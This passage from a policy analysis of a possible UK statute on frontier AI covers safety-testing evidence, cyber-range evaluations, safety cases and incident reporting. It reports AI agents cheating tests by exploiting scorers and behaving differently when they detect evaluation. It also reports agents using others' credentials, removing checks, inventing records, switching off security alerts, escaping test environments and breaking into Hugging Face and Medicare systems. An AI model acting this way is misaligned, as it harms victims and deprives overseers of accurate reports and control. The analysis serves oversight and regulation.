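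The Australian committee has suggested partial protection for companies that must give certain authorities information about possible unauthorised activity. Regulators could not use that information as grounds for a penalty, but they could investigate independently. A similar British rule would encourage engineers to speak openly without giving their employer immunity.

Goodwill has in any case proved an unreliable basis for access. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that AISI's access took 17 days to restore after the White House asked American companies to withhold new models. Narayan was confident afterwards that testing would continue, but he conceded that Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (The Indian Express). The risk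 to goodwill is therefore a reason to keep the voluntary agreements alongside a law. The law could set a minimum level of access, and companies could keep sharing prototypes and explanations that its drafters would not think to list.

### How the UK duty would differ from EU law

Developers already prepare much of this information for the EU. There is no British text to compare, so the right-hand column of the table is inferred from the proposals above and from Ofcom's powers.

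| Information | EU law and Code of Practice | Probable UK duty |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a large training run | Within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold, or of learning that the model will meet it | Before the run starts |
| Design, data and computation | When the AI Office asks | When the regulator issues an information notice |
| Test results | In a model report around the time of release, for companies that signed the Code | Before release |
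| Use of the running model | When the AI Office demands it | Before release, for designated models |
| Weights | No routine transfer | Examination on the developer's machines, if at all |

The UK and EU systems would be most similar on documentation. If the British regulator accepted the EU's format, a developer could reuse the file it keeps for the EU's AI Office at little extra cost. The UK might also follow the EU in requiring developers to submit the file only when it is needed, since a small regulator would struggle to read every update from every company.

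The UK and EU rules would differ more on access to the model itself. The EU's AI Office can demand access, but developers do not have to offer it before each release. In Britain, AISI already tests models before release by agreement, and both the committee and the Ada Lovelace Institute want this testing to have legal backing. A statute based on their proposals would require developers to allow time for outside testing before launch. Requiring them to wait for the testers' approval would take a separate power to delay or prohibit a release.

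## What would count as evidence of safety testing?

According to the press reports of April 2024, developers might have to provide evidence of their safety testing. In a statute, that could become a duty to run tests, to show the government the results, or to prove that the model is safe enough for its intended use.

A developer could test a model and report the results without showing that the model is safe. On 1 December 2026, AISI published a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts. If a developer ran the same test on its own model and sent the government that result, it would have tested and reported. But the result would be evidence of danger, and neither duty would require the developer to act on it.

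*Affirmative safety* (2024) argues that companies developing or deploying high-risk AI should have to prove safety by presenting a case that their activities keep risks below acceptable thresholds. This burden of proof matters most when there is too little evidence to tell whether a model is safe, because the developer would then fail to meet its duty. If the duty were only to test, a regulator that wanted to object would have to show that the model was dangerous.

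The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee comes close to this position. It wants developers of designated high-risk systems to substantiate their safety claims, and it wants mandatory, independently scrutinised safety assessments before those systems are deployed. Developers told the committee they would not release unsafe models, but according to the Society for Computers and Law's website, MPs heard that each company applies its own threshold and judges whether its model meets it. Until ministers define acceptable risk, a British developer asked to prove that its model is safe enough would have to choose the standard itself.

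### How a capability evaluation works

A capability evaluation starts with a harm, such as a cyber attack on a company. The testers choose a task that represents the harm, build an environment where the model can attempt it safely, and decide what will count as success. They then give the model tools and a budget, run it several times and score the runs.

AISI's December test, described in its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), followed this pattern. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. It represents a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The model started on a computer connected to the network, without a password for it. It had to take administrative control of the research department's Windows systems, and it proved it had done so by recovering a scrambled copy of the administrator's password. AISI had not planted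 a route for it to find.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported that the older GPT-6 Astra solved all 11 of the runs it completed, and that a technical fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, an even older model, failed every time, which shows that the range was hard enough to separate one generation of models from the next.

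The score alone would mislead a regulator because it leaves out the test conditions, which Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. It had also switched off a built-in Windows protection that did not work well on the simulated machines. A mistake in the router's settings let the models appear to be inside the network already, so they could skip a stage that AISI had meant them to complete.

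These conditions made the attack easier than it would be against a well-defended company. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. A statute should therefore require developers to report the whole set-up, including any mistakes, along with the score.

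### Results with and without safeguards

A safeguard test uses the model with its protections on. Testers write requests that the model should refuse, try to get past the refusals and filters, and record how often they succeed and how long it takes. The developer fixes the weaknesses, and the testers try again. Some tests also cover attacks on the customer. Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI models, tried 15 ways of slipping malicious instructions, in disguise, to models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that the chance of success was 94.3% against the weakest model, from Nvidia, and 2.3% against Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

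*Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues that companies must report results both with and without safeguards. Suppose a model breaks into a network in all 12 test runs without safeguards and in none with them. It is safe only while the safeguards hold, and anyone who stole its weights could remove them. A model that fails to break in even without safeguards poses less risk if its weights leak. Someone who saw only the results with safeguards could not tell the two models apart.

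Companies have differed in which test results they publish. OpenAI reported results for its o1 model both with and without safeguards. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the model with safeguards, while Anthropic tested versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that rarely refused requests and gave no results for the versions with safeguards. These examples are old, but all of them would have satisfied a statute that asked only for "test results".

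### What a small number of runs can show

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", an easier AISI range that simulates a small, weakly defended company. It succeeded in 3 runs out of 10. The observed rate is 30%, but luck plays a large part in ten attempts. Statisticians express the uncertainty as an interval of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. The Wilson interval suits small samples:

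(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of runs and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 runs (*p* = 0.3, *n* = 10), its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 60%.

Ten failures in ten attempts do little to show that a model is safe. If the true success rate is *r*, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − r)^10. For a rate of 26% this is about 5%, so at 95% confidence ten failures rule out only rates above 26%. An attacker who used a model with a 26% success rate ten times would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

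More runs narrow the range. The table gives the highest success rate that remains plausible after a series of failed runs, and the cost of those runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median of $168 each.

| Runs, all failures | Highest plausible success rate | Cost of the runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | about $1,700 |
| 30 | 9.5% | about $5,000 |
| 100 | 3% | about $17,000 |
| 299 | 1% | about $50,000 |

Developers can easily afford $50,000, so cost does not justify reporting only ten runs. Building the range is a bigger obstacle, since AISI spent five months on Zero Energy. Running one range 299 times also provides little evidence about networks with a different design. Guidance could require developers to report the number of runs and the confidence interval for every result, and to test a model in several environments before claiming that it cannot do something.

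### Who decides what counts as a success?

Models sometimes cheat in tests, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task. Testers then have to decide how to count the run. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, faced this problem in June 2026 when it estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the cheating.

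If a law set a threshold at 40 hours, the scoring rule would determine whether the same model fell above or below it. The choice of rule would most affect developers whose models cheat often, giving them a strong interest in it. Gray Swan measured how often models cheated across 25 scenarios and found rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

No single scoring rule suits every test. In a hacking test, an unexpected route into the network is often a success, because a criminal would use it too. If the model instead reads the answer from the scoring program, the result shows that it will break rules to reach a goal, but not that it can hack. A statute could leave these scoring decisions to guidance but require developers to choose their rule before the test and to report the result under the alternatives as well.

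The choice of measure is also open to dispute. In an essay on 30 November, OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies should prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) explains that the company wants to base the thresholds on perplexity (how well a model predicts the next part of a text) and other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The published values come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders cannot check them, and a British regulator could hardly enforce a threshold it could not measure.

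The government may already be preparing some of the necessary rules. As of April, ministers planned to publish best practice on evaluating models in July, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). 10 Downing Street has since said that AISI will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Neither the best practice nor the standards would bind developers unless a law referred to them.

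### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations during real use. Both authors work at OpenAI. The test measured whether an agent respected warnings it encountered during a long task. The real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

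All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The usual fear is the opposite, that a model will behave well only when watched. In 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being evaluated, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of cases in real use.

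A model's belief about what a test measures appears to affect its score more than whether it notices the test. When models correctly guessed that they should respect warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. When they guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions, which can make ignoring a warning look right, they succeeded only 22.8% of the time. Hsu and Arnesen then found in an experiment that telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its score, but naming the correct objective raised the score substantially and naming the incorrect one lowered it substantially.

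The study covers six models from one company and its matching of tests to real cases is approximate, so it cannot rule out that models sometimes hide dangerous behaviour. It does show that a safety score can be too high or too low. The problem is likely to grow, since OpenAI says each generation of its models recognises tests more easily. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models' awareness of tests had risen from almost none to nearly the American level within a few months.

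A statute could require developers to report how often a model's output mentioned being tested, and to compare test results with records of real use. Developers cannot make that comparison before anyone has used the model. Internal deployment would supply the first records, but by then the developer would be relying on a model whose tests it could not fully trust.

### Weak tests and changed models

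A low score may mean only that the testers did not try hard enough. Getting a model to do its best is called elicitation, and it includes giving the model better tools, more time and clearer instructions. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* explains that AISI told readers to treat its December results as the models' minimum ability. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. If a specialist government body can underestimate models by this much, a developer's assurance that a model lacks some ability needs careful checking.

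Outside testers often work under limits that attackers do not face. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that the longest continuous access one company had given an outside evaluator before a release was between three and five weeks. The company also capped queries, although at a higher level than for customers. An attacker can keep trying for as long as the model is on sale. A developer can also get a low score by putting little effort into testing, so the evidence should include the budget, tools and time that testers had.

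Test results also go out of date, because a developer may later retrain the model, replace a filter or connect the model to new tools. The Commons committee's proposal for reassessment after material changes would address this, but it is hard to define which changes are material. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, point out that AI products receive regular updates and never reach a final version, so a rule that treated every update as material would leave developers permanently under assessment. A developer could run a short, fixed set of tests on every update and repeat the full assessment only if the scores changed by more than chance would explain.

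The committee's proposal also doesn't cover new evidence about a model that hasn't changed. The Cabinet Office said AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release in September, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*. AISI did not publish the Zero Energy result until December. A better test can reveal an ability that a model had all along, and a statute should require the developer to reconsider its assessment when that happens.

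### Building a safety case

Test results need an explanation of why they justify a decision, and a safety case provides one. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines a safety case as a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system can be used safely enough in a particular setting. The developer normally prepares it before a major decision, such as a release, and an independent third party reviews it. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases.

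Suppose a developer wants to sell access to a model that can solve Zero Energy. The developer claims that customers will very rarely get enough help from the model to break into a British water company's network. It can't argue that the model lacks the ability, so it has to argue from its safeguards. The table sets out such a case with invented results.

| Argument | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
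| Filters block requests for help with an attack | Skilled testers made 299 attempts and all failed | Attackers may find a method that the testers missed |
| Staff catch customers who get past the filters | Staff caught all 29 simulated attackers | An attacker may spread the work over many accounts |
| Nobody can steal the weights and run the model without filters | A security firm tried to steal them and failed | A foreign intelligence service has more time and people |

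The first row supports a failure rate of no more than about 1% for the filters. By the same calculation, catching 29 attackers out of 29 supports a miss rate of no more than about 10% for the staff. If the two kinds of failure are unrelated, the developer can multiply them:

0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001, or one attempt in 1,000

But an attacker who disguises the work as routine maintenance may fool both the filters and the staff. If everyone who beats the filters also escapes notice, the rate stays at one in 100. No test in the table checked whether this happens, so a reviewer should ask for one in which the same attackers face both defences.

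The reviewer also needs to know how many attempts to expect. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, 10,000 attempts a year would produce about ten successes. Ministers would therefore need to set an acceptable risk for the whole release as well as for each attempt. The case also covers only the use it describes. If the developer later published the weights, anyone could remove the filters, and the case would no longer hold.

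Writing out the case this way makes weak assumptions easier to find, but it can't reveal a danger that nobody thought of. The developer also chooses which evidence to present, so a regulator would want the complete test records as well as the argument.

The 29 November *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) sets out a more general doubt held by the institute's two directors. They had no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would suffice for much more capable systems. They also believed, though they called this highly uncertain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. Burnham read that passage out to MPs, according to The Straits Times.

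Safety cases are still useful despite the letter, because a developer can show how a particular filter performed on a particular model. But that result would be weak evidence that the same kind of filter would work on a much more capable successor, so the developer would need to test it again on the new model. Where no technique has been shown to work, a strict duty to prove safety would prevent the model from being used until someone developed a technique that did.

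### Testing before internal use

Most of the tests described so far inform a decision about release, but a developer may have started using the model internally months earlier. The Commons committee wants the new safeguards to apply to that internal use too.

Internal use needs a different safety case because the users are employees, which makes filters against criminal customers less important. The developer has to show that the model cannot leave the systems assigned to it, that staff will notice if it misbehaves and that nobody can steal it. Some of this evidence must exist before testing begins, because the model that attacked Hugging Face escaped during a test.

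OpenAI's audits, as Infobae describes them, show the kinds of failure such a case would have to address. The company gives auditing agents large amounts of computing power to search for failures. They found models that had used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that blocked their progress and invented records without telling the user. In a separate internal incident, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, an office messaging service. The agent took this to include security notifications and switched off the alerts, which a test of whether the model would help a criminal would not have detected.

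AISI's letter gives another reason to test models before companies use them internally. Companies already use AI systems to build the next generation, and according to UA.News, AISI warned that signs of AI improving itself without human involvement might appear only after the process had begun. In that case, evidence gathered at release would come too late.

Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed American legislation that would require risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or deploys it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. He also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Anthropic has adopted a trial wait of 14 days, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. A waiting period is evidence of safety testing only if someone uses it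 to run tests. Fourteen days is enough time for about 20 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra's median length, one after another, although a tester with enough computers could run hundreds at once.

### Who should check the evidence?

The developer knows its model best and can test it earliest, but it loses money if the tests delay a release, and it competes with companies that may be less careful. After the Hugging Face attack, ministers were asked in a letter on the UK Parliament website how confident they were that developers' evaluations were robust enough. The Commons committee recommends giving a regulator the power to require independent verification, so that the public does not have to rely on ministers' confidence.

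Paid auditors could do that work, so the civil service wouldn't have to employ every specialist itself. But an auditor that the developer chooses and pays may fear losing the contract if it reports bad news. Gray Swan says it funds its public assessments itself and controls their conclusions, but it has also developed 12 safety tests with Nvidia, whose models it assesses. Gray Swan's published results were unfavourable to Nvidia, which counts in its favour, though an outsider can't tell how it would treat a larger client. A regulator could reduce this conflict of interest by choosing the auditor and charging the developer, as Ofcom can do with skilled persons.

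The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports that Amodei would place outside evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators might come to share the staff's view of the risks, especially if they hoped to work for the company later.

AISI sells nothing to developers and can consult the NCSC and other security agencies, but its position creates conflicts of interest. It needs developers' goodwill to obtain models, which could make it reluctant to publish a damaging result, and it answers to ministers who want AI investment and good relations with Washington. It also helps companies repair their safeguards, so it might end up judging work it had helped to design. AISI's December report was unflattering to OpenAI, so these pressures have not stopped it from publishing unfavourable results. However, the report covered only one company's models, and AISI said it expected to test other developers'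 models later.

The Commons committee wants a regulator separate from AISI, while the Joint Committee on Human Rights proposes a statutory body with the power to test systems in every sector before they reach the market. Ludlam and colleagues doubt that one body could know enough about fields as different as healthcare and legal services. Their objection is weaker against a statute limited to frontier models, because the main tests for those models concern a few dangers common to all sectors.

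### How far would EU evidence satisfy a British law?

EU law already requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them and reduce the risks, and the Code of Practice asks signatories for reports that contain most of the material for a safety case. A METR template for companies following the Code shows how the reasoning might work. The company compares the measured risk with tiers it has defined, considers how well its safeguards work and adds a safety margin that depends on the uncertainty. If a model succeeded in 3 out of 10 runs, for example, a cautious company could base its decision on a success rate of 60% instead of 30%.

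In the template, independent assessment "may inform" the decision. The Code itself requires outside evaluation, with some exceptions, and the company decides what risk is acceptable. The Commons committee would make independent scrutiny compulsory for high-risk systems and have ministers decide what risk is acceptable.

A developer could probably submit its EU report in Britain as the core of its evidence. It would have to add an independent reviewer's opinion and show that the model met the British threshold, even if its own threshold was looser. If the statute covered internal deployment, the developer would also need to produce much of this evidence earlier than for the EU, where reports are tied to release.

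## Which harms and incidents would developers have to disclose?

A duty to disclose harms would require developers to report when a model, even a well-tested one, does something they did not expect. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised that amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would include "identifying and reporting on serious incidents and near misses", according to Infosecurity Magazine. The Bill now has a clause on incidents involving AI agents, but the clause does not appear to place a general reporting duty on frontier developers.

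### Dangers, incidents and near misses

Suppose a developer's evaluation shows that its new model can take over a water company's pumps. The developer has found a danger, but nobody has been harmed. If an agent built on the model later takes over real pumps, that is an incident. If the agent instead gets an engineer's password but a monitor cuts it off before it logs in, that is a near miss.

Dangers found in testing, incidents and near misses call for different rules. A danger found in testing may last for months, so the government needs to hear about it before the developer uses the model more widely, but a few hours' delay makes little difference. An incident may still be spreading, and the victim may not know who is responsible. A near miss is rarely an emergency, but it shows how a safeguard failed, and a regulator that collects many reports of near misses can see whether several companies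 share a weakness.

No British text sets out which harms and incidents developers would have to disclose. The rules in the table are inferred from ministers' statements, the EU's Code of Practice and the Bill's deadlines for essential services.

| | Danger found in testing | Incident | Near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model reaches a set capability threshold, or a new test overturns an earlier assessment | The developer suspects that its model caused serious harm or entered a system without permission | A safeguard fails, or an agent leaves its test environment, without serious harm |
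| Who is told | The regulator and AISI | The regulator, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the victim | The regulator |
| How fast | Within days, and before wider use | Within 24 to 72 hours | Within days if grave, otherwise in a periodic summary |
| What is published | The general finding, once safeguards are in place | A summary, once the victim has repaired the weakness | Totals and lessons, without company names |

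Several events of 2026 are borderline cases. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* reports that a few of Anthropic's models reached live systems during tests. A configuration mistake had left supposedly isolated environments connected to the internet, and the models had been told they were in a simulation. A developer whose models damaged nothing might call this a near miss, but the system's owner would call it a break-in. A statute could prevent this dispute by defining any unauthorised entry into someone else's system as an incident.

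The trigger for disclosure also has to cover cases where the developer's role is uncertain. TechRadar reported that researchers had attributed more than 2,000 malicious packages uploaded to RubyGems in May to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI said it could not confirm the allegation that its agents had tried to exploit a flaw there. If the duty began only when a developer had confirmed its role, the developer could delay a report by continuing to investigate. If the duty began at reasonable suspicion, the developer would have to report earlier and could correct the report later.

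### What the Bill requires of essential services

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill amends the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which set security rules for services such as energy, water, transport and health. The government's *Summary of the Bill* says the Bill is meant to protect the services people need to switch on lights, get safe water and use the NHS. It extends the rules to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT, among others.

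The 2018 regulations give essential services up to 72 hours to report a significant incident. According to Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025), the Bill would instead require an organisation to notify its regulator and the NCSC within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, and to send a report within 72 hours. Data centres and providers of digital or managed services might also have to tell affected customers promptly.

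These duties fall on the organisation that suffers the incident. If an AI agent disabled a water company's pumps, the water company would have to report the incident, but the agent's developer would not unless the Bill also covered the developer.

The Bill might cover some developers as providers of digital services. The 2018 regulations use that term for online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing. A company that lets customers run a model on its computers resembles a cloud provider, but it is unclear whether it meets the definition. Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones tabled an amendment, published by UK Parliament, that would add "an AI product or service" to the list. In their explanatory statement, they ask whether the definition already includes generative AI models and agents. Members often table such probing amendments to get a minister to explain a bill on the record,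 without expecting to change it.

The Bill also leaves out much of the economy. According to Mondaq, Lord Birt objected that it covers only 12 sectors of national infrastructure. It largely excludes government departments too, though ministers promised to review this after an AI-assisted attack on the Department for Work and Pensions in late November.

### The clause on AI agents

Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told MPs that ministers must prepare for serious incidents in which AI systems "act beyond their instructions". A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled its AI clause. According to Telecompaper, the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI cyber security incidents occur and stop them from happening again.

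According to Miller, ministers can use the clause's power to gather information only if a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent has caused an incident. The phrase is not self-explanatory, and the minister had no example ready when Chi Onwurah asked for one in the Commons on 24 November.

In ordinary English, a company loses control of an agent when the agent does something its instructions forbid, or carries on after someone tries to stop it. The company loses oversight when it can no longer see what the agent is doing. Both happened before the attack on Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used a message board to exchange 70,000 messages and files over several days without anyone noticing, according to Mondaq.

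The phrase fits deliberate misuse less well. If a criminal directs an agent to attack a hospital and the agent obeys, the criminal controls it throughout. The hospital would still have to report the attack under the Bill's general rules. But the government might be unable to use the AI clause to ask the developer how its safeguards failed, even though the answer could help protect other hospitals.

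Miller raises a different problem, which is that a company cannot lose oversight it never had. Taken literally, the clause would treat a company that watched its agents and then lost track of them more strictly than one that never watched them. A court would probably resist that result, since an unwatched agent that causes an incident is also out of control. Regulations could remove the doubt by defining loss of oversight to include failing to set up any monitoring.

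Ministers have left the details to secondary legislation, after a consultation with industry. Those details will probably include what a company must hand over, how quickly, and whether it must keep records of its agents' actions in case the government asks for them. Until ministers make the regulations, a company cannot know what the clause would require.

The Bill is in its final stages but is not yet law. It began in the Commons in November 2025, and the government tabled the AI clause at what Smith called the final substantive stage for amendments. Smith complained that Monday 26 October was likely to be the only real chance to scrutinise the clause. But MPs debated the Bill again on 24 November, after the Lords had added the clause, and around 1 December ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still called the Bill "upcoming".

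### Does the clause reach AI firms worldwide?

Smith wrote that the clause would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere, test their platforms, require them to test their own models and penalise any that refused. Miller described a power to ask questions after something has gone wrong.

The wording Miller quotes supports the narrower account of when ministers could act. "Loss of oversight or control" describes the cause of an incident, so an incident must happen before ministers could use the power. They could not rely on this wording to inspect a developer merely because it was training a powerful model. Telecompaper describes the amendment's purpose as learning how incidents occur, which also suggests a power to investigate past events. An investigator might want a developer to run tests on the model involved, which could explain part of Smith's description.

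Smith's reading is stronger on the Bill's geographic reach. The Bill covers companies that provide relevant services in the UK, wherever they are established, according to the law firm Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. It also lets regulators designate "critical suppliers" to essential services, and Smith argues that these could include the developer of a model used by an energy company or data centre. If a British electricity network relied on an OpenAI model to balance supply and demand, the energy regulator might designate OpenAI even though it is in San Francisco.

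That argument is weaker for open-weight models, which Smith also includes. A company that has published a model may have no contract or continuing relationship with the energy company that downloaded it, so the publisher is hard to call a supplier. The clause may also exclude a developer that no regulator has designated and that provides no other service covered by the Bill. The regulations could clarify this.

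The best reading is therefore that the clause could apply to companies in any country, but only for incidents connected with the services the Bill protects. It would not create general supervision of frontier AI. This reading does not settle whether a foreign company would have to comply in practice.

### How the rules would have applied to Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own role on 20 July. The Bill was not in force, but we can estimate what effect it would have had.

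Hugging Face stores AI models and lets customers run them on its computers, so it might count as a cloud provider. If it did, and if the attack had a significant effect in the UK, it would have had 24 hours to notify its British regulator and the NCSC. It knew about the attack by 16 July, so its notice would have been due by 17 July and its fuller report by 19 July. Hugging Face could not have named OpenAI as the source in either one, because OpenAI itself did not know it was the source until 20 July.

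OpenAI would not automatically have had to report the attack. Once regulations were in place, ministers might have used the AI clause to ask the company for information, but only if the attack counted as an incident under the Bill and they already knew that an OpenAI agent was involved.

OpenAI has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The five days ran from 20 July, so OpenAI's first report was due by 25 July. The Commission could not yet impose fines, but the underlying duty to report already applied.

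A British duty on developers could be faster. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers of frontier models to report incidents whatever sector the harm occurs in, and the state's attorney general can enforce civil penalties, according to Mondaq's *NY Enacts RAISE Act Amid Federal AI Security Push*. Developers must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, while California allows 15 days in most cases. Under a British version of New York's rule, OpenAI would have had to report by 23 July.

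### How they would have applied to Medicare

In the second case, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

The table compares the deadlines in both cases. The Medicare deadlines are ranges because they depend on which day in August OpenAI found out. The earlier date assumes 1 August and the later one 31 August.

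| Rule | Hugging Face | Medicare files |
|---|---|---|
| UK Bill, notice from the victim | 17 July at the latest, if the Bill covers Hugging Face | None, because no UK service was affected |
| UK Bill, AI clause | No fixed date; the government would have to ask | None |
| EU Code, serious cybersecurity breach (5 days) | 25 July | 6 August to 5 September |
| Developer-wide duty (72 hours) | 23 July | 4 August to 3 September |

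OpenAI told Australia at least a week later than a 72-hour rule would have allowed. It is less clear whether OpenAI would have missed the EU deadline. The AI Office might have classed the event as a breach of fundamental rights, because medical records are private, and allowed 15 days for the report. OpenAI would then have been on time if it had discovered the access on or after 26 August. It is also unclear whether the EU duty covers harm that occurs entirely in Australia.

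In either case the report would have gone to Brussels under the EU rules, which would not have required OpenAI to tell the Australian authorities, who most needed to know. A British developer-wide duty could have the same fault if it required a report only to a British regulator, so the statute should also require developers to tell the victim. Another amendment to the Bill limits international information sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, according to Telecompaper. Australia belongs to Five Eyes, so a British authority might have been able to pass on the warning.

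If the agent had opened files at a British public body, the reporting duties would have depended on which body it was. The 2018 regulations cover NHS trusts, so a trust would have had to report a significant incident. The Department for Work and Pensions would not have had to report under the Bill. Data protection law would have required either to tell the Information Commissioner's Office within 72 hours if the access was a personal data breach that put people at risk. But all these deadlines start when the organisation finds out. If a body covered by the Bill had noticed nothing until OpenAI wrote to it on 10 September, it could have complied by giving notice the next day.

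OpenAI learned of the access 44 to 74 days after it happened, then took another 10 to 40 days to tell Australia. A strict reporting deadline would have begun when OpenAI learned of the access, so it could have shortened only the second, shorter period. Commenting on the Medicare case, Neal Swaelens, the head of Manifold Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that mandatory reporting must come with oversight of agents as they run, so that companies catch incidents when they happen.

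If the deadline starts when a company learns of an incident, the company also has a reason not to look for incidents. Starting it when the incident happens would be unfair, since OpenAI's time to report the Medicare access would have expired on 21 June, weeks before it knew. A statute could instead start the deadline when the developer knew or should have known of the incident, and require the developer to keep and review its agents' records. A developer could not review every action by hand when its agents work around the clock, but it could automatically check for attempts to log in to systems outside the task.

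### Near misses

Narayan promised that companies would report near misses, but the Bill may not achieve this. At Miller's company, HelmGuard, staff monitoring AI agents found that the agents had changed colleagues' code, skipped required reviews and installed software the company had not approved. One agent tried to obtain secrets from live systems, but the company's defences stopped it. Miller notes that the Bill would let the company choose whether to report this, because it caused no incident.

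Clause 15 of the Bill covers events "capable of having" an adverse effect as well as those that have had one. An incident in which an AI agent steals an administrator's password and is then cut off could meet this definition. However, organisations have to report only significant incidents, and an attempt that fails early may not be significant.

An MP has tried to widen the clause and a peer has tried to narrow it. In the Commons committee in February 2026, the Conservative MP Ben Spencer proposed making it relevant whether an incident involved a kind of AI failure not seen before in that sector, even if someone had prevented the damage (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). This is a sensible test, because other companies will not have prepared for a new kind of failure. In the Lords, Baroness Neville-Jones proposed replacing "capable of having" with "likely to have" (UK Parliament amendment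 paper). The agent with the stolen password, for example, was capable of causing harm but was no longer likely to once the company had cut it off.

British workplace safety law offers a more precise method. The Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences Regulations 2013 list events that employers must report even if nobody was hurt, such as the collapse of a crane or the accidental release of a dangerous germ. An employer only has to check whether an event is on the list, rather than estimate how bad the outcome could have been.

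A list for frontier AI could include an agent leaving its test environment, using a password nobody gave it, switching off monitoring, or copying its own parameters to another computer. A developer can recognise all of these events from its records. The list would miss new kinds of failure, so it would work best alongside something like Spencer's test. It should also cover incidents in developers' internal tests, which essential services would not report because they were not involved.

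### Employees who report their employer

A regulator that depends on companies' reports will not hear about an incident that a company hides or classifies as harmless, though an employee may know that it happened or that it was harmful. In the RubyGems case, independent researchers revealed what OpenAI had not formally reported to the AI Office, but outsiders cannot see an incident that stays inside a laboratory.

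The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 already protects workers in Britain from dismissal or mistreatment if they reveal certain kinds of wrongdoing in the public interest. These include crimes, breaches of a legal obligation and dangers to health or safety. A contract cannot take this protection away, so a confidentiality agreement could not stop an engineer from making a protected disclosure.

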